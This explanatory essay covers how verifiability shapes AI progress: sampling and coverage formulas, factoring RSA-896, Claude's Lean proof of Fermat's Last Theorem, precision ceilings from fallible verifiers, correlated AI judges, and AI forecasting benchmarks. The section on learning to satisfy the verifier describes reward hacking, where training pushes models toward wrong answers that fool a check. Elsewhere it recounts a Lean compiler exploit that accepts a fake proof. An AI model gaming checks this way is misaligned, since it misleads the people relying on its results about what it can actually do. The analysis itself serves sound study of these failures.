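The same verifier can also help raise p, so the system needs fewer attempts in future. AI developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A training program gives the model a problem with a checkable answer, and the model writes several answers, say sixteen. The verifier marks each one 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make passing answers more likely and failing ones less likely, and moves on to the next problem.

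In a common version of the method, each answer's adjustment depends on how far its mark is from the group's average. If four of the sixteen answers pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing answer counts for +0.75 and each failing one for −0.25. If all sixteen fail, every mark equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

Training therefore depends on coverage too. A model with a 1% chance of passing per attempt has only about a 15% chance of producing at least one passing answer in a group of sixteen, so it learns nothing from most of its work on such problems. If training raises p from 1% to 10%, the number of attempts needed for 95% coverage falls from 299 to 29. If the improvement carries over to new problems, the attempts on old problems have also served as practice for them.

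Wei's proposed "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Each of Wei's five conditions matters because of how the training loop works. People must agree on what a good solution is before anyone can write the check. Running checks quickly, and many at once, allows more adjustments in the same time. When the checks have little noise, the adjustments usually go in the right direction. If solutions are easy to rank from better to worse, the model can learn from the better failures even when no attempt fully succeeds.

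As evidence, Wei points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. But Wei also says that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years met the first four conditions, and that benchmarks that didn't would have struggled to become popular. Because these benchmarks almost all test verifiable tasks, they show that AI can learn such tasks but give little evidence of how much worse it does on others. The reasons based on the training loop support the law better.

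AlphaEvolve, the Google system that Wei uses as an example, improves its attempts by ranking them. A computer can measure the outer hexagon around any valid arrangement of eleven unit hexagons, so AlphaEvolve can keep the smaller arrangements and try variations on them. Later attempts build on the best earlier ones, so they don't meet the coverage formula's assumption that attempts are independent.

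Wei notes that this resembles overfitting, which means doing well on training examples but not on new ones. Overfitting is usually a fault, but here the only goal is to solve one open problem. The score is reliable for that arrangement of hexagons, but it would be poor evidence that AlphaEvolve could answer a different question well without a score to guide it.

### Factoring a 270-digit number

RSA encryption depends on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product. Cryptographers had long used one such product, the 270-digit RSA-896, as a challenge. Weis (2026) found its two 135-digit factors with the help of Anthropic's Claude on September 19, 2026, and published them in *RSA-896*.

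Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two factors, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, which ends in 391, as RSA-896 does. Only the full multiplication proves the answer correct, and it requires no trust in Claude or Weis.

Even with this perfect check, random guessing would have kept coverage at practically zero however long anyone tried, because there are more than 10^132 primes with 135 digits. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to roughly 1,100 GPUs running the whole time.

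The software used a known method, the general number field sieve, according to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?*. The sieve looks for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the number to be factored. For 91, the numbers 10 and 3 work, since their squares, 100 and 9, both leave a remainder of 9. Therefore 91 divides 10² − 3², which equals (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), or 7 × 13. For a 270-digit number, such pairs are far too rare to find directly, so the sieve builds one from a huge number of smaller results that a computer can find and check separately.

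A problem can be hard to solve even when its answer is easy to check. One multiplication would also verify the factors of RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit challenge number, but as of December 1, 2026, the site still listed it as unbroken, with an estimated difficulty about 35 billion times that of RSA-896. Wei's prediction that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify could still come true, because it has no deadline. But the example shows why it matters whether solutions can be ranked. A wrong factor gives no indication of how close it is to a correct one, so a system like AlphaEvolve would have nothing to improve on.

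### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematical proofs are much harder to check than multiplications. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that a prize announced in 1908 attracted 621 incorrect proofs in its first year. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, several mathematicians reviewed it for two months before a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles took a year to repair the gap, and the correct proof, published in 1995, was 129 pages long.

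In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent eleven days writing a version of this proof that a computer could check. They produced about 13 million lines of Lean, the language of a widely used proof assistant. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally suggested priorities, but they wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. The argument was not new. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to do the same job, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what this kind of checking can now do.

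*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the final checking. Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), explain that only this kernel needs to be trusted, which makes Lean well suited to proofs written by AI.

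Lean also checks the parts of a proof separately, which greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. Suppose a proof has ten steps and each attempt at a step works half the time. If the checker can check only the whole proof, one attempt in 1,024 succeeds on average. If it can check each step separately, the prover needs an average of two attempts per step, or twenty for the whole proof. The Fermat proof contains 29,511 separate theorems, so no realistic number of attempts at the whole proof would have been enough.

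The agents still made mistakes. They usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, but on the last day one agent approved a false lemma (an intermediate theorem). Another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. If nobody had noticed, the agents would have wasted time looking for a proof of the lemma that Lean would accept, but the mistake could not have made the final theorem wrong.

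Checking the parts of a proof separately can miss circular reasoning. The agents' platform checked each theorem assuming that the theorems it relied on were true, so two theorems that relied on each other could both have passed. So when the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem "Proved", one agent warned the team that this was not yet the final test. The proof later passed a recheck that rebuilt all of it from its source and looked for circular reasoning. Two independently written checkers also accepted it.

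No checker can decide whether the formal statement matches what people meant. For Fermat's theorem this is a small risk, because the statement is one line long and a program confirmed that it matched the one in Lean's main community library. Longer statements rest on many definitions, any of which could be wrong. Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* uses seven tiny Lean files to show how this can go wrong, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. The three that used misleading definitions or types passed every automated check of the proof, and only reading the definitions revealed the trick. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run several tests before relying on AI-written Lean code.

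The software can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security firm got Lean to show check marks beside an absurdly short proof. Lean's compiled code returned a whole text when asked for a piece of it from an impossibly distant position, although the result should have been empty by Lean's own definition. The firm used this mismatch to derive a contradiction, which can be used to prove anything, including Fermat's theorem. The kernel was not at fault, and a command that lists a proof's assumptions showed an extra one that amounted to trusting the compiler. Anthropic reports that its proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't depend on this trick.

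### When checking is harder than solving

Wei gives several examples of tasks where checking is as hard as solving, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every fact in an essay may take longer than writing it, and the diet of bison and broccoli would take years to test. People can sometimes make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance, as when a teacher prepares an answer key or a programmer writes good tests.

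A more general objection from computer science is that producing a solution sometimes seems easier than checking one. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has replied that the checker doesn't need to be able to judge every program. If it isn't clear whether a program stops, the checker can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. In the same way, someone who asked for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and got one of 6.0000001 inches could ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler. A checker who does this acts like the overly strict verifier from the coverage formula, which rejects many good answers but accepts no bad ones, so getting an accepted answer takes more attempts.

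Christiano's reply is convincing when any good solution will do, but it is less helpful when the question is fixed. For example, someone may need to know whether a particular bridge will last fifty years.

It also has trouble with claims that something is absent. Software is secure only if no input lets an attacker in, and a dishonest programmer could hide a weakness in code that looks obviously safe. Christiano answers that a weakness is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, so people can use AI systems to search for weaknesses and demonstrate the ones they find. This is a good way to remove weaknesses, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that none are left. A proof checker could provide that assurance for some programs, but only after someone had correctly stated, in formal terms, what makes the program secure.

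## What do more attempts buy when the check can be fooled?

Most checks are less reliable than a proof checker. Programmers usually test a program by running it on a limited set of inputs, so a faulty program passes if none of those inputs exposes the fault. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe an AI model that was asked to write a program that returns only the positive numbers from a list. Its program wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers but passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

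A verifier that accepts some wrong answers has a false acceptance rate above zero. Each extra attempt is another chance to solve the problem, but also another chance to produce a wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

### The success formula

Iyengar works out how these two effects combine. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp. The verifier accepts an attempt, whether correct or wrong, with probability s = a + f(1 − p).

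If the system makes N independent attempts and submits one of the accepted answers at random, its chance of submitting a correct answer is:

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The term 1 − (1 − s)^N is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt, and it has the same form as the coverage formula. The ratio a/s is the chance that an accepted answer is correct. If the verifier accepts nothing, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure.

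More attempts bring 1 − (1 − s)^N closer to 1 but do not change a/s, so the success rate can never exceed a/s, which is called the precision ceiling. If f is zero, s equals a and the ceiling is 100%.

If a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones, and the model solves a problem 5% of the time, then a is 0.0475, s is 0.0665, and the ceiling is 0.0475/0.0665, or 71%. The table shows how the same verifier performs on easier and harder problems.

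| Chance of solving the problem per attempt | Success after 1 attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | Precision ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 36% | 71% | 71% |
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 31% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 4% | 5% |

An answer that the verifier accepts is less likely to be correct when the problem is harder for the model. With the same verifier, an accepted answer is almost certainly right if the model solves such problems half the time, and almost certainly wrong if it solves them one time in a thousand.

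When the verifier accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is correct are multiplied by t/f, which is 47.5 here. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the odds start at 1 to 19, and acceptance raises them to 2.5 to 1, or 71%. At 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise only to about 1 to 2. With this verifier, accepted answers are more often wrong than right on any problem that the model solves less than about 2% of the time.

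A few attempts may not reveal how much a fallible verifier limits success. On the problem with a 5% chance per attempt, a verifier that accepted no wrong answers would give a success rate of 39% after ten attempts, only three percentage points more than the fallible one. After a hundred attempts, it would give 99% instead of 71%. A developer who tried the system with only a few attempts could easily conclude that the verifier was good enough, then find that many more attempts improved the success rate less than expected.

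Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result using different mathematics in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*. They found that the gains from a fallible verifier level off, and that the shortfall depends on the difference t − f. For a system that keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer, their formula simplifies to the same ceiling, a/s. If t equals f, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and the ceiling is p, the success rate of a single unchecked attempt.

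### When a stricter verifier helps

When a verifier accepts some wrong answers, the ceiling depends on the ratio t/f, so rejecting correct answers lowers it. But a stricter verifier can still be worthwhile if it cuts f by a larger proportion than t. Suppose a stricter version of the verifier in the table accepts 50% of correct answers and 0.2% of wrong ones. On the problem with a 5% chance per attempt, the ceiling rises from 71% to 93%, although only 2.5% of attempts are now both correct and accepted.

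A strict verifier therefore works better with many attempts than with few. Iyengar tested this on an AI system that repaired real software faults, using an AI verifier to estimate whether each repair was correct. When the system had one attempt per fault, rejecting every repair rated below 50% lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier discarded some correct repairs and the system had no second attempt to replace them. Iyengar's planning method used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient one for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more.

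In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) replayed stored attempts at mathematics and programming problems and found that false acceptances do more damage than false rejections on hard problems. The models solved these problems only 1% to 9% of the time, and the system had an average of 16 attempts per problem. Bae used a related model's record on the same problems to favor those that looked solvable. With a perfect verifier, this raised the share of the hardest set solved from 14% to 27%.

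Bae then added errors to the verifier. Rejecting 20% of correct answers did little harm, but accepting 2% of wrong ones cut the gain by about 40%, and accepting 5% almost eliminated it. The system stops working on a problem as soon as the verifier accepts an answer, so a false acceptance also prevents it from finding the right one. Bae concludes that the false acceptance rate must be well below the rate at which the model solves the problems, which agrees with the calculation from odds. A 2% false acceptance rate is therefore too high for problems that the model solves 1% of the time.

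### Programs that pass the tests but are wrong

Stroebl and colleagues gave the first full account of this limit and measured it on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They had strong and weak models write at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task. They used the original tests as the verifier, then ran the accepted programs on the many additional tests in HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which other researchers had already produced, to find out which programs were correct. If the additional tests also miss some faults, the original tests are even less reliable than the study suggests.

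Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that pass limited tests. A simpler explanation, based on the formula, is that a weaker model has a lower p, so a larger share of its accepted programs would be wrong even if its mistakes were no more likely to pass the tests than a stronger model's.

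A weaker model's wrong programs are less likely to pass the tests. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval+ and found that the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an old and weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they mainly compared the share of accepted programs that were wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted.

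Both findings can hold at once. Suppose GPT-4o solves a task 90% of the time, Vicuna-7B solves it 10% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program. If each model writes 1,000 programs, GPT-4o gets 100 wrong and the tests accept 31 of those, so 31 of its 931 accepted programs (3%) are wrong. Vicuna-7B gets 900 wrong and the tests accept about 14 of those, so 14 of its 114 accepted programs (12%) are wrong. GPT-4o's wrong programs are much more likely to pass the tests, but it writes so few of them that its accepted programs are still more reliable.

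A strong model's wrong program is probably close to correct and fails only on unusual inputs, which limited tests are likely to miss. A verifier's false acceptance rate therefore depends on the model it checks, and a developer who switches to a stronger model should measure it again. Verifiers that give scores instead of a pass or fail are easier to adjust. Iyengar found that, with 16 of 19 such verifiers, more of the wrong mathematics answers from the larger of two Llama models passed a fixed threshold. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, more of the larger model's wrong answers passed with only 9 of the 19 verifiers, about what chance would give.

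### When to stop trying

According to the formula, more attempts never reduce the chance of submitting a correct answer, but they also raise the chance of submitting a wrong one. On the problem with a 5% chance of a correct answer per attempt, the system submits a wrong answer 2% of the time after one attempt, 14% after ten and 29% in the long run. Someone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one may want to stop early.

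Stroebl and colleagues studied this by giving a system one point for each correct program it submitted and subtracting points for each wrong one. When the penalty for a wrong program was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in their main comparison, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. When the penalty for a wrong program was high enough, it was best to make no attempts at all.

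When a wrong answer loses four points, submitting an accepted answer raises the expected score only if the answer is right more than 80% of the time. Answers accepted by the verifier in the table easily meet this standard on a problem the model solves half the time, but not on one it solves 5% of the time. It is usually unclear in advance whether a problem is easy or hard, but each failed attempt makes it more likely to be hard. By the sixth attempt, the system has solved most of the easy problems, so any answer that passes is more likely to be a false acceptance.

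The best number of attempts varied a great deal between models. With more attempts, false acceptances became much more common for Llama-3.1-70B but increased only slowly for the Code Llama and Command models. When errors did little harm, it was worth giving those slower-rising models many more attempts. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference, so five attempts is not a general rule.

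### How often mathematicians rejected accepted answers

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, provide more direct evidence that accepted answers get worse as more attempts are needed. They had the model Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and a verifier accepted a solution if its final answer matched the answer key. They then grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution, leaving out problems where the verifier accepted both of the first two.

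Three mathematicians with PhDs graded 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group each solution came from. Two AI judges graded 1,000 from each group.

| Share of accepted solutions judged wrong by | 2 attempts | 3 to 4 attempts | 5 to 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

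Nearly half (49%) of the solutions that took five to eight attempts were unsound, although the verifier had accepted all of them. With 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could easily be chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is about three standard errors. The AI judges' ratings showed the same upward trend in much larger samples.

These figures include solutions that reached the right number by bad reasoning, so they overstate the risk for someone who needs only the number. They are a better guide for someone who wants to learn from the solution or train a model on it. Only one mathematician graded each solution, so the study doesn't show how often the mathematicians would have disagreed.

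If the mathematicians were right, the AI judges missed most of the bad solutions. The Qwen judge, for example, flagged 12.6% of the solutions in the hardest group, about a quarter of the mathematicians' rate. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found a similar weakness on reasoning problems stated in ordinary language. A weak AI verifier and a strong one each rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers from the strongest model tested.

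### Why more judges may not help

One remedy is to ask several AI judges and accept an answer only if most of them approve. This would work very well if the judges made mistakes independently. Nine such judges, each right 68% of the time, would almost never all approve a wrong answer.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine AI judges from seven model families. Their main task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and a verdict counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. The judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 290 of those, or 90.9%. If their errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99% of the time. The best single judge also matched or beat the whole panel in all three versions of the test. The human majority may be debatable on some of the unanimous items,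 but that would not explain why the panel did no better than its best judge.

Statisticians can express this overlap as an effective number of judges. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For Kohli's panel, ρ was 0.39 and the effective number of independent judges was 2.2. As the number of judges n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost through shared errors.

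Better judges are not necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two responses was better. Ten judges based on smaller models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three judges built on leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

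Adding five weaker judges to a panel of six strong ones roughly doubled its effective number, a measure of how much new evidence each vote adds, because the two groups made different mistakes. But the three leading models alone were still slightly more accurate on the main test, at 93.3% compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. A panel can have many independent votes that are individually poor.

Iyengar found the same overlap among judges of mathematics answers. A third of 11,015 wrong answers to problems from the MATH-500 test fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Taking a majority vote can make matters worse. If six judges accept a wrong answer, the vote always accepts it, while a single judge picked at random would accept it only three times in four.

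Iyengar gives the exact condition under which voting lowers the precision ceiling. Suppose that moving from one judge to a majority vote changes the true acceptance rate from t₁ to tₖ and the false acceptance rate from f₁ to fₖ. The ceiling falls if:

fₖ/f₁ > tₖ/t₁

Voting hurts when it increases acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptance of right ones. In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers each fool three-quarters of the judges, and the other 40% each fool one judge in twenty. A single judge accepts 47% of wrong answers, but the majority of a very large panel accepts 60%. If every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers, voting leaves that rate unchanged, and the ceiling for a model that is right 40% of the time falls from 56% to 50%.

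On MATH-500, replacing one judge with a majority vote of nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. These increases, by factors of 1.05 and 1.03, barely meet the condition, and the effect on the success rate was negligible. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, voting cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised acceptance of right ones. With 64 attempts, it raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points. Adding judges can therefore help, but only a test on questions with known answers will show whether it does.

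Adding more tests can fail for the same reason as adding more judges. *Verification Trap* (2026) examined AI verifiers that wrote their own tests for programs from a false premise about the task. On one set of tasks, increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 barely changed how often the system picked a wrong program when a correct one was available. On another set, it made only a modest difference. All the tests reflected the same misunderstanding, so a program based on that misunderstanding could pass 30 tests as easily as 5.

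Voting, which selects the answer a model reaches most often, requires no verifier. But it succeeds only on problems where the most common answer is correct, as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains. Llama-3-8B-Instruct found at least one correct answer for 98% of the MATH problems, but Iyengar reports that the accuracy of voting stopped rising at about 43%. For more than half of the problems, the model's attempts included a correct answer that voting did not select.

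### Learning to satisfy the verifier

A faulty verifier does more lasting damage when developers use it for training, because reinforcement learning makes accepted answers more likely whether or not they are correct. A model is rewarded equally for solving more problems and for writing wrong answers that are better at fooling the verifier.

Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time, and training raises the false acceptance rate from 2% to 20% without making the model any better at the problem. The share of attempts that the verifier accepts rises from 7% to 24%, which looks like rapid progress, but the precision ceiling falls from 71% to 20%. Only a check that the training did not use, such as a mathematician or a new set of tests, would reveal that the model had not improved.

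A check that can be fooled is especially risky on hard problems. If a model solves a problem one time in a thousand and makes sixteen attempts, it has about a 1.5% chance of getting a correct answer accepted and a 28% chance of getting a wrong one accepted. When one wrong answer passes and the other fifteen fail, the average mark is 0.0625. The wrong answer's mark is 0.94 above that average, so the training program adjusts the model strongly toward it.

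Rao and colleagues tested a related form of training by replacing 20% of the answers in the key with "0". A model that made 16 attempts per problem gave the false answer in 28.1% of cases, compared with 4.3% for a model that made two. The extra attempts gave the model many more chances to find an answer the verifier would accept.

Making fewer attempts reduces a model's exposure to a faulty verifier, but the model with two attempts did not end up better at mathematics. Over four rounds of training, its accuracy fell from 20.0% to 12.7%, while the model with 16 attempts went from 19.5% to 19.1%. Rao and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of training examples, since two attempts often produced no accepted solution. Their own method also used only two attempts, but when both failed, it gave the model the expected answer and had it write a corrected solution. It then discarded corrections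 whose reasoning did not lead to that answer. The model trained this way matched the false answers in only 4.9% of cases and finished with an accuracy of 20.4%.

### Can retries replace ability?

The precision ceiling also gives the strongest support so far to the rival explanation that ability matters most. If a strong model's success rate on a single attempt is higher than a weak model's ceiling, the weak model cannot catch up by trying again. With the verifier in the table, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time cannot get past 32%, so a model that solves it 40% of the time does better with one attempt and no verifier.

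On both sets of programming tasks, Stroebl and colleagues found weaker models that could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts, because too many of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

This qualifies Brown and colleagues' finding that five attempts by a cheap DeepSeek model fixed more software bugs than one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They counted a bug as fixed if any of the five attempts passed the benchmark's tests. A programmer with a new bug may not have tests that good, and would then have to use a less reliable verifier to choose among the five attempts.

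A defender of the thesis could reply that the verifier creates the ceiling, so the remedy is better feedback. If the false acceptance rate in the example fell from 2% to 0.02%, the weak model's ceiling would rise from 32% to 98%, and with enough attempts the weak model would outperform the stronger model's single attempt. This is a good reply in fields where people can build such a verifier, such as formal mathematics. Elsewhere, a better model may be much easier to get than a verifier that is a hundred times more reliable.

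Ability and feedback are also hard to separate, because developers often train strong models on answers that a verifier has checked. The formula takes p as given, so it cannot show how much of a strong model's advantage came from this training.

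## How accurate are AI forecasters on questions the world later answers?

Forecasting questions about future events are much harder to game than software tests or AI judges. When a forecaster gives a probability for next month's election, the result doesn't exist yet, so she cannot memorize it, look it up or adjust her answer until it matches. Nor does the result depend on how persuasive her reasons were.

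Future events are especially useful for testing AI models, whose training data may include the answers to a published test. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, point out that no training data can contain the outcome of an event that has not happened. The disadvantage is that testers have to wait for the outcomes of many questions, often for several months.

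### ForecastBench

Bastani and colleagues run ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters, at the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks they give AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions. Software generates half, the "dataset questions", from public statistics. One from September 2025 was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. The other half, the "market questions", come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One was whether American health authorities would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026. A system's overall score is the average of its scores on the two halves.

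The human forecasts come from superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. Newer AI systems have answered different questions, which may have been easier or harder, so ForecastBench adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. For market questions, the adjustment depends on how well the market price predicted the outcomes. For dataset questions, a statistical model jointly estimates each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty, using systems that took part in several rounds. If one system scored 0.12 in 2024 and 0.15 in 2025, the model would estimate that the 2025 questions were harder and adjust newcomers' scores in their favor.

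In October 2025, the superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best AI model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. These scores were 68% and 60% lower, respectively, than the score for always forecasting 50%. The general public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd within a year. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in AI scores in a straight line and predicted that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

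On market questions, this version of the test gave models the market's forecast from about ten days earlier, and GPT-4.5 mostly copied it. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts, and 26 of 122 were identical to them. Its score on those questions therefore mainly measured the traders' skill. But models that did not see the market forecasts were also improving on market questions, and at a faster rate, so copying cannot explain all the progress.

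In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyze their reasoning before it gives a final probability.

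The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these results proves that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters, because a test can easily miss a small difference. The lower p-values give somewhat more reason to suspect that superforecasters are more accurate.

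Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI system had done before. A few months earlier, the superforecasters had a clear lead on these questions, 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The Brier Index is a version of the Brier score on which always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

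### FutureEval

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments called FutureEval, in which AI systems ("bots") and professional forecasters answer the same questions, so neither side has harder ones. In spring 2026, 173 bots took part in a tournament with 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus had chosen mainly for their track records, answered 99 of them. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

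Metaculus combines the ten professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and does the same for ten leading bots. It chooses the bots by their scores on questions the professionals did not answer, because choosing them by their scores on the shared questions would favor bots that were lucky on them.

If the bots gave probability b to what actually happened and the professionals gave it probability h, the bots' score on a yes-or-no question is:

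score = 100 × ln(b/h)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The table shows the average score for each tournament that included professionals. To show the size of the gap, it also gives the probability the bots would have had to assign to the correct outcome of a single question to earn that score, if the professionals had assigned it 60%.

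| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability if professionals gave 60% | Statistically significant lead for professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 54% | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 55% | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50% | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 49% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 60% | No |

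*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap, so a difference this large would be unsurprising if the two teams were equally good. The p-value also implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true difference could plausibly be as much as six points in either direction. The results are strong evidence that the bots have closed most of the 20-point gap from 2025, but much weaker evidence that the teams are exactly equal.

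Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. These rankings add up each forecaster's points, so a bot loses places if it leaves questions unanswered. In the spring, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut had a higher average than six of the professionals but came fifteenth because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Answering fewer questions also made its average less certain.

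The reason the bots improved is less clear. In early 2025, a simple bot that asked one model the same question five times and combined the answers could win the tournament. In spring 2026, the best simple bot came eighteenth, behind bots that found and combined information in more elaborate ways. But when Metaculus surveyed the bots' makers, the feature most strongly linked to a high score was the use of GPT-5.4, one of the newest models at the time. The survey compared 33 features, so this link could be due to chance, but it fits the rival explanation that the predictor's general ability matters most.

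Adding more bots to a team did not reliably improve its score. All 274 bots together scored −12.08 against the professionals in summer 2026, far worse than the best ten. Averaging many forecasts can cancel errors that differ between bots, but it also gives weight to bots that forecast badly.

### The dispute over parity

In July 2026, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast*. It objected that AI systems keep improving and entering new rounds, while the human score comes from one round in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone in that round and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are important parts of their usual method. The Good Judgment Project's experiments had already shown that teamwork makes forecasts more accurate, so the 2024 score probably understates what superforecasters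 can do together.

The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges much of this. It warns that its statistical comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time and that results may change as more events happen. It also says the evidence fits parity better than an AI lead. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had apparently published no results by early December. On November 19, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July post as evidence that AI forecasters equal or beat the best human forecasters.

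FutureEval avoids the problems with the human score. The professionals answer the same questions in the same period, and they can talk to one another. Good Judgment cited FutureEval to support its argument because the professionals led by a large margin in the results available at the time. The spring and summer 2026 results do not support that argument.

Good Judgment's complaint about the choice of questions is harder to dismiss. ForecastBench's market questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Looking up statistics helps a lot with such questions, and AI systems do that quickly. Good Judgment says its clients ask about new risks and political situations with little data. FutureEval covers many subjects, including geopolitics, but its questions also have to resolve within a few months.

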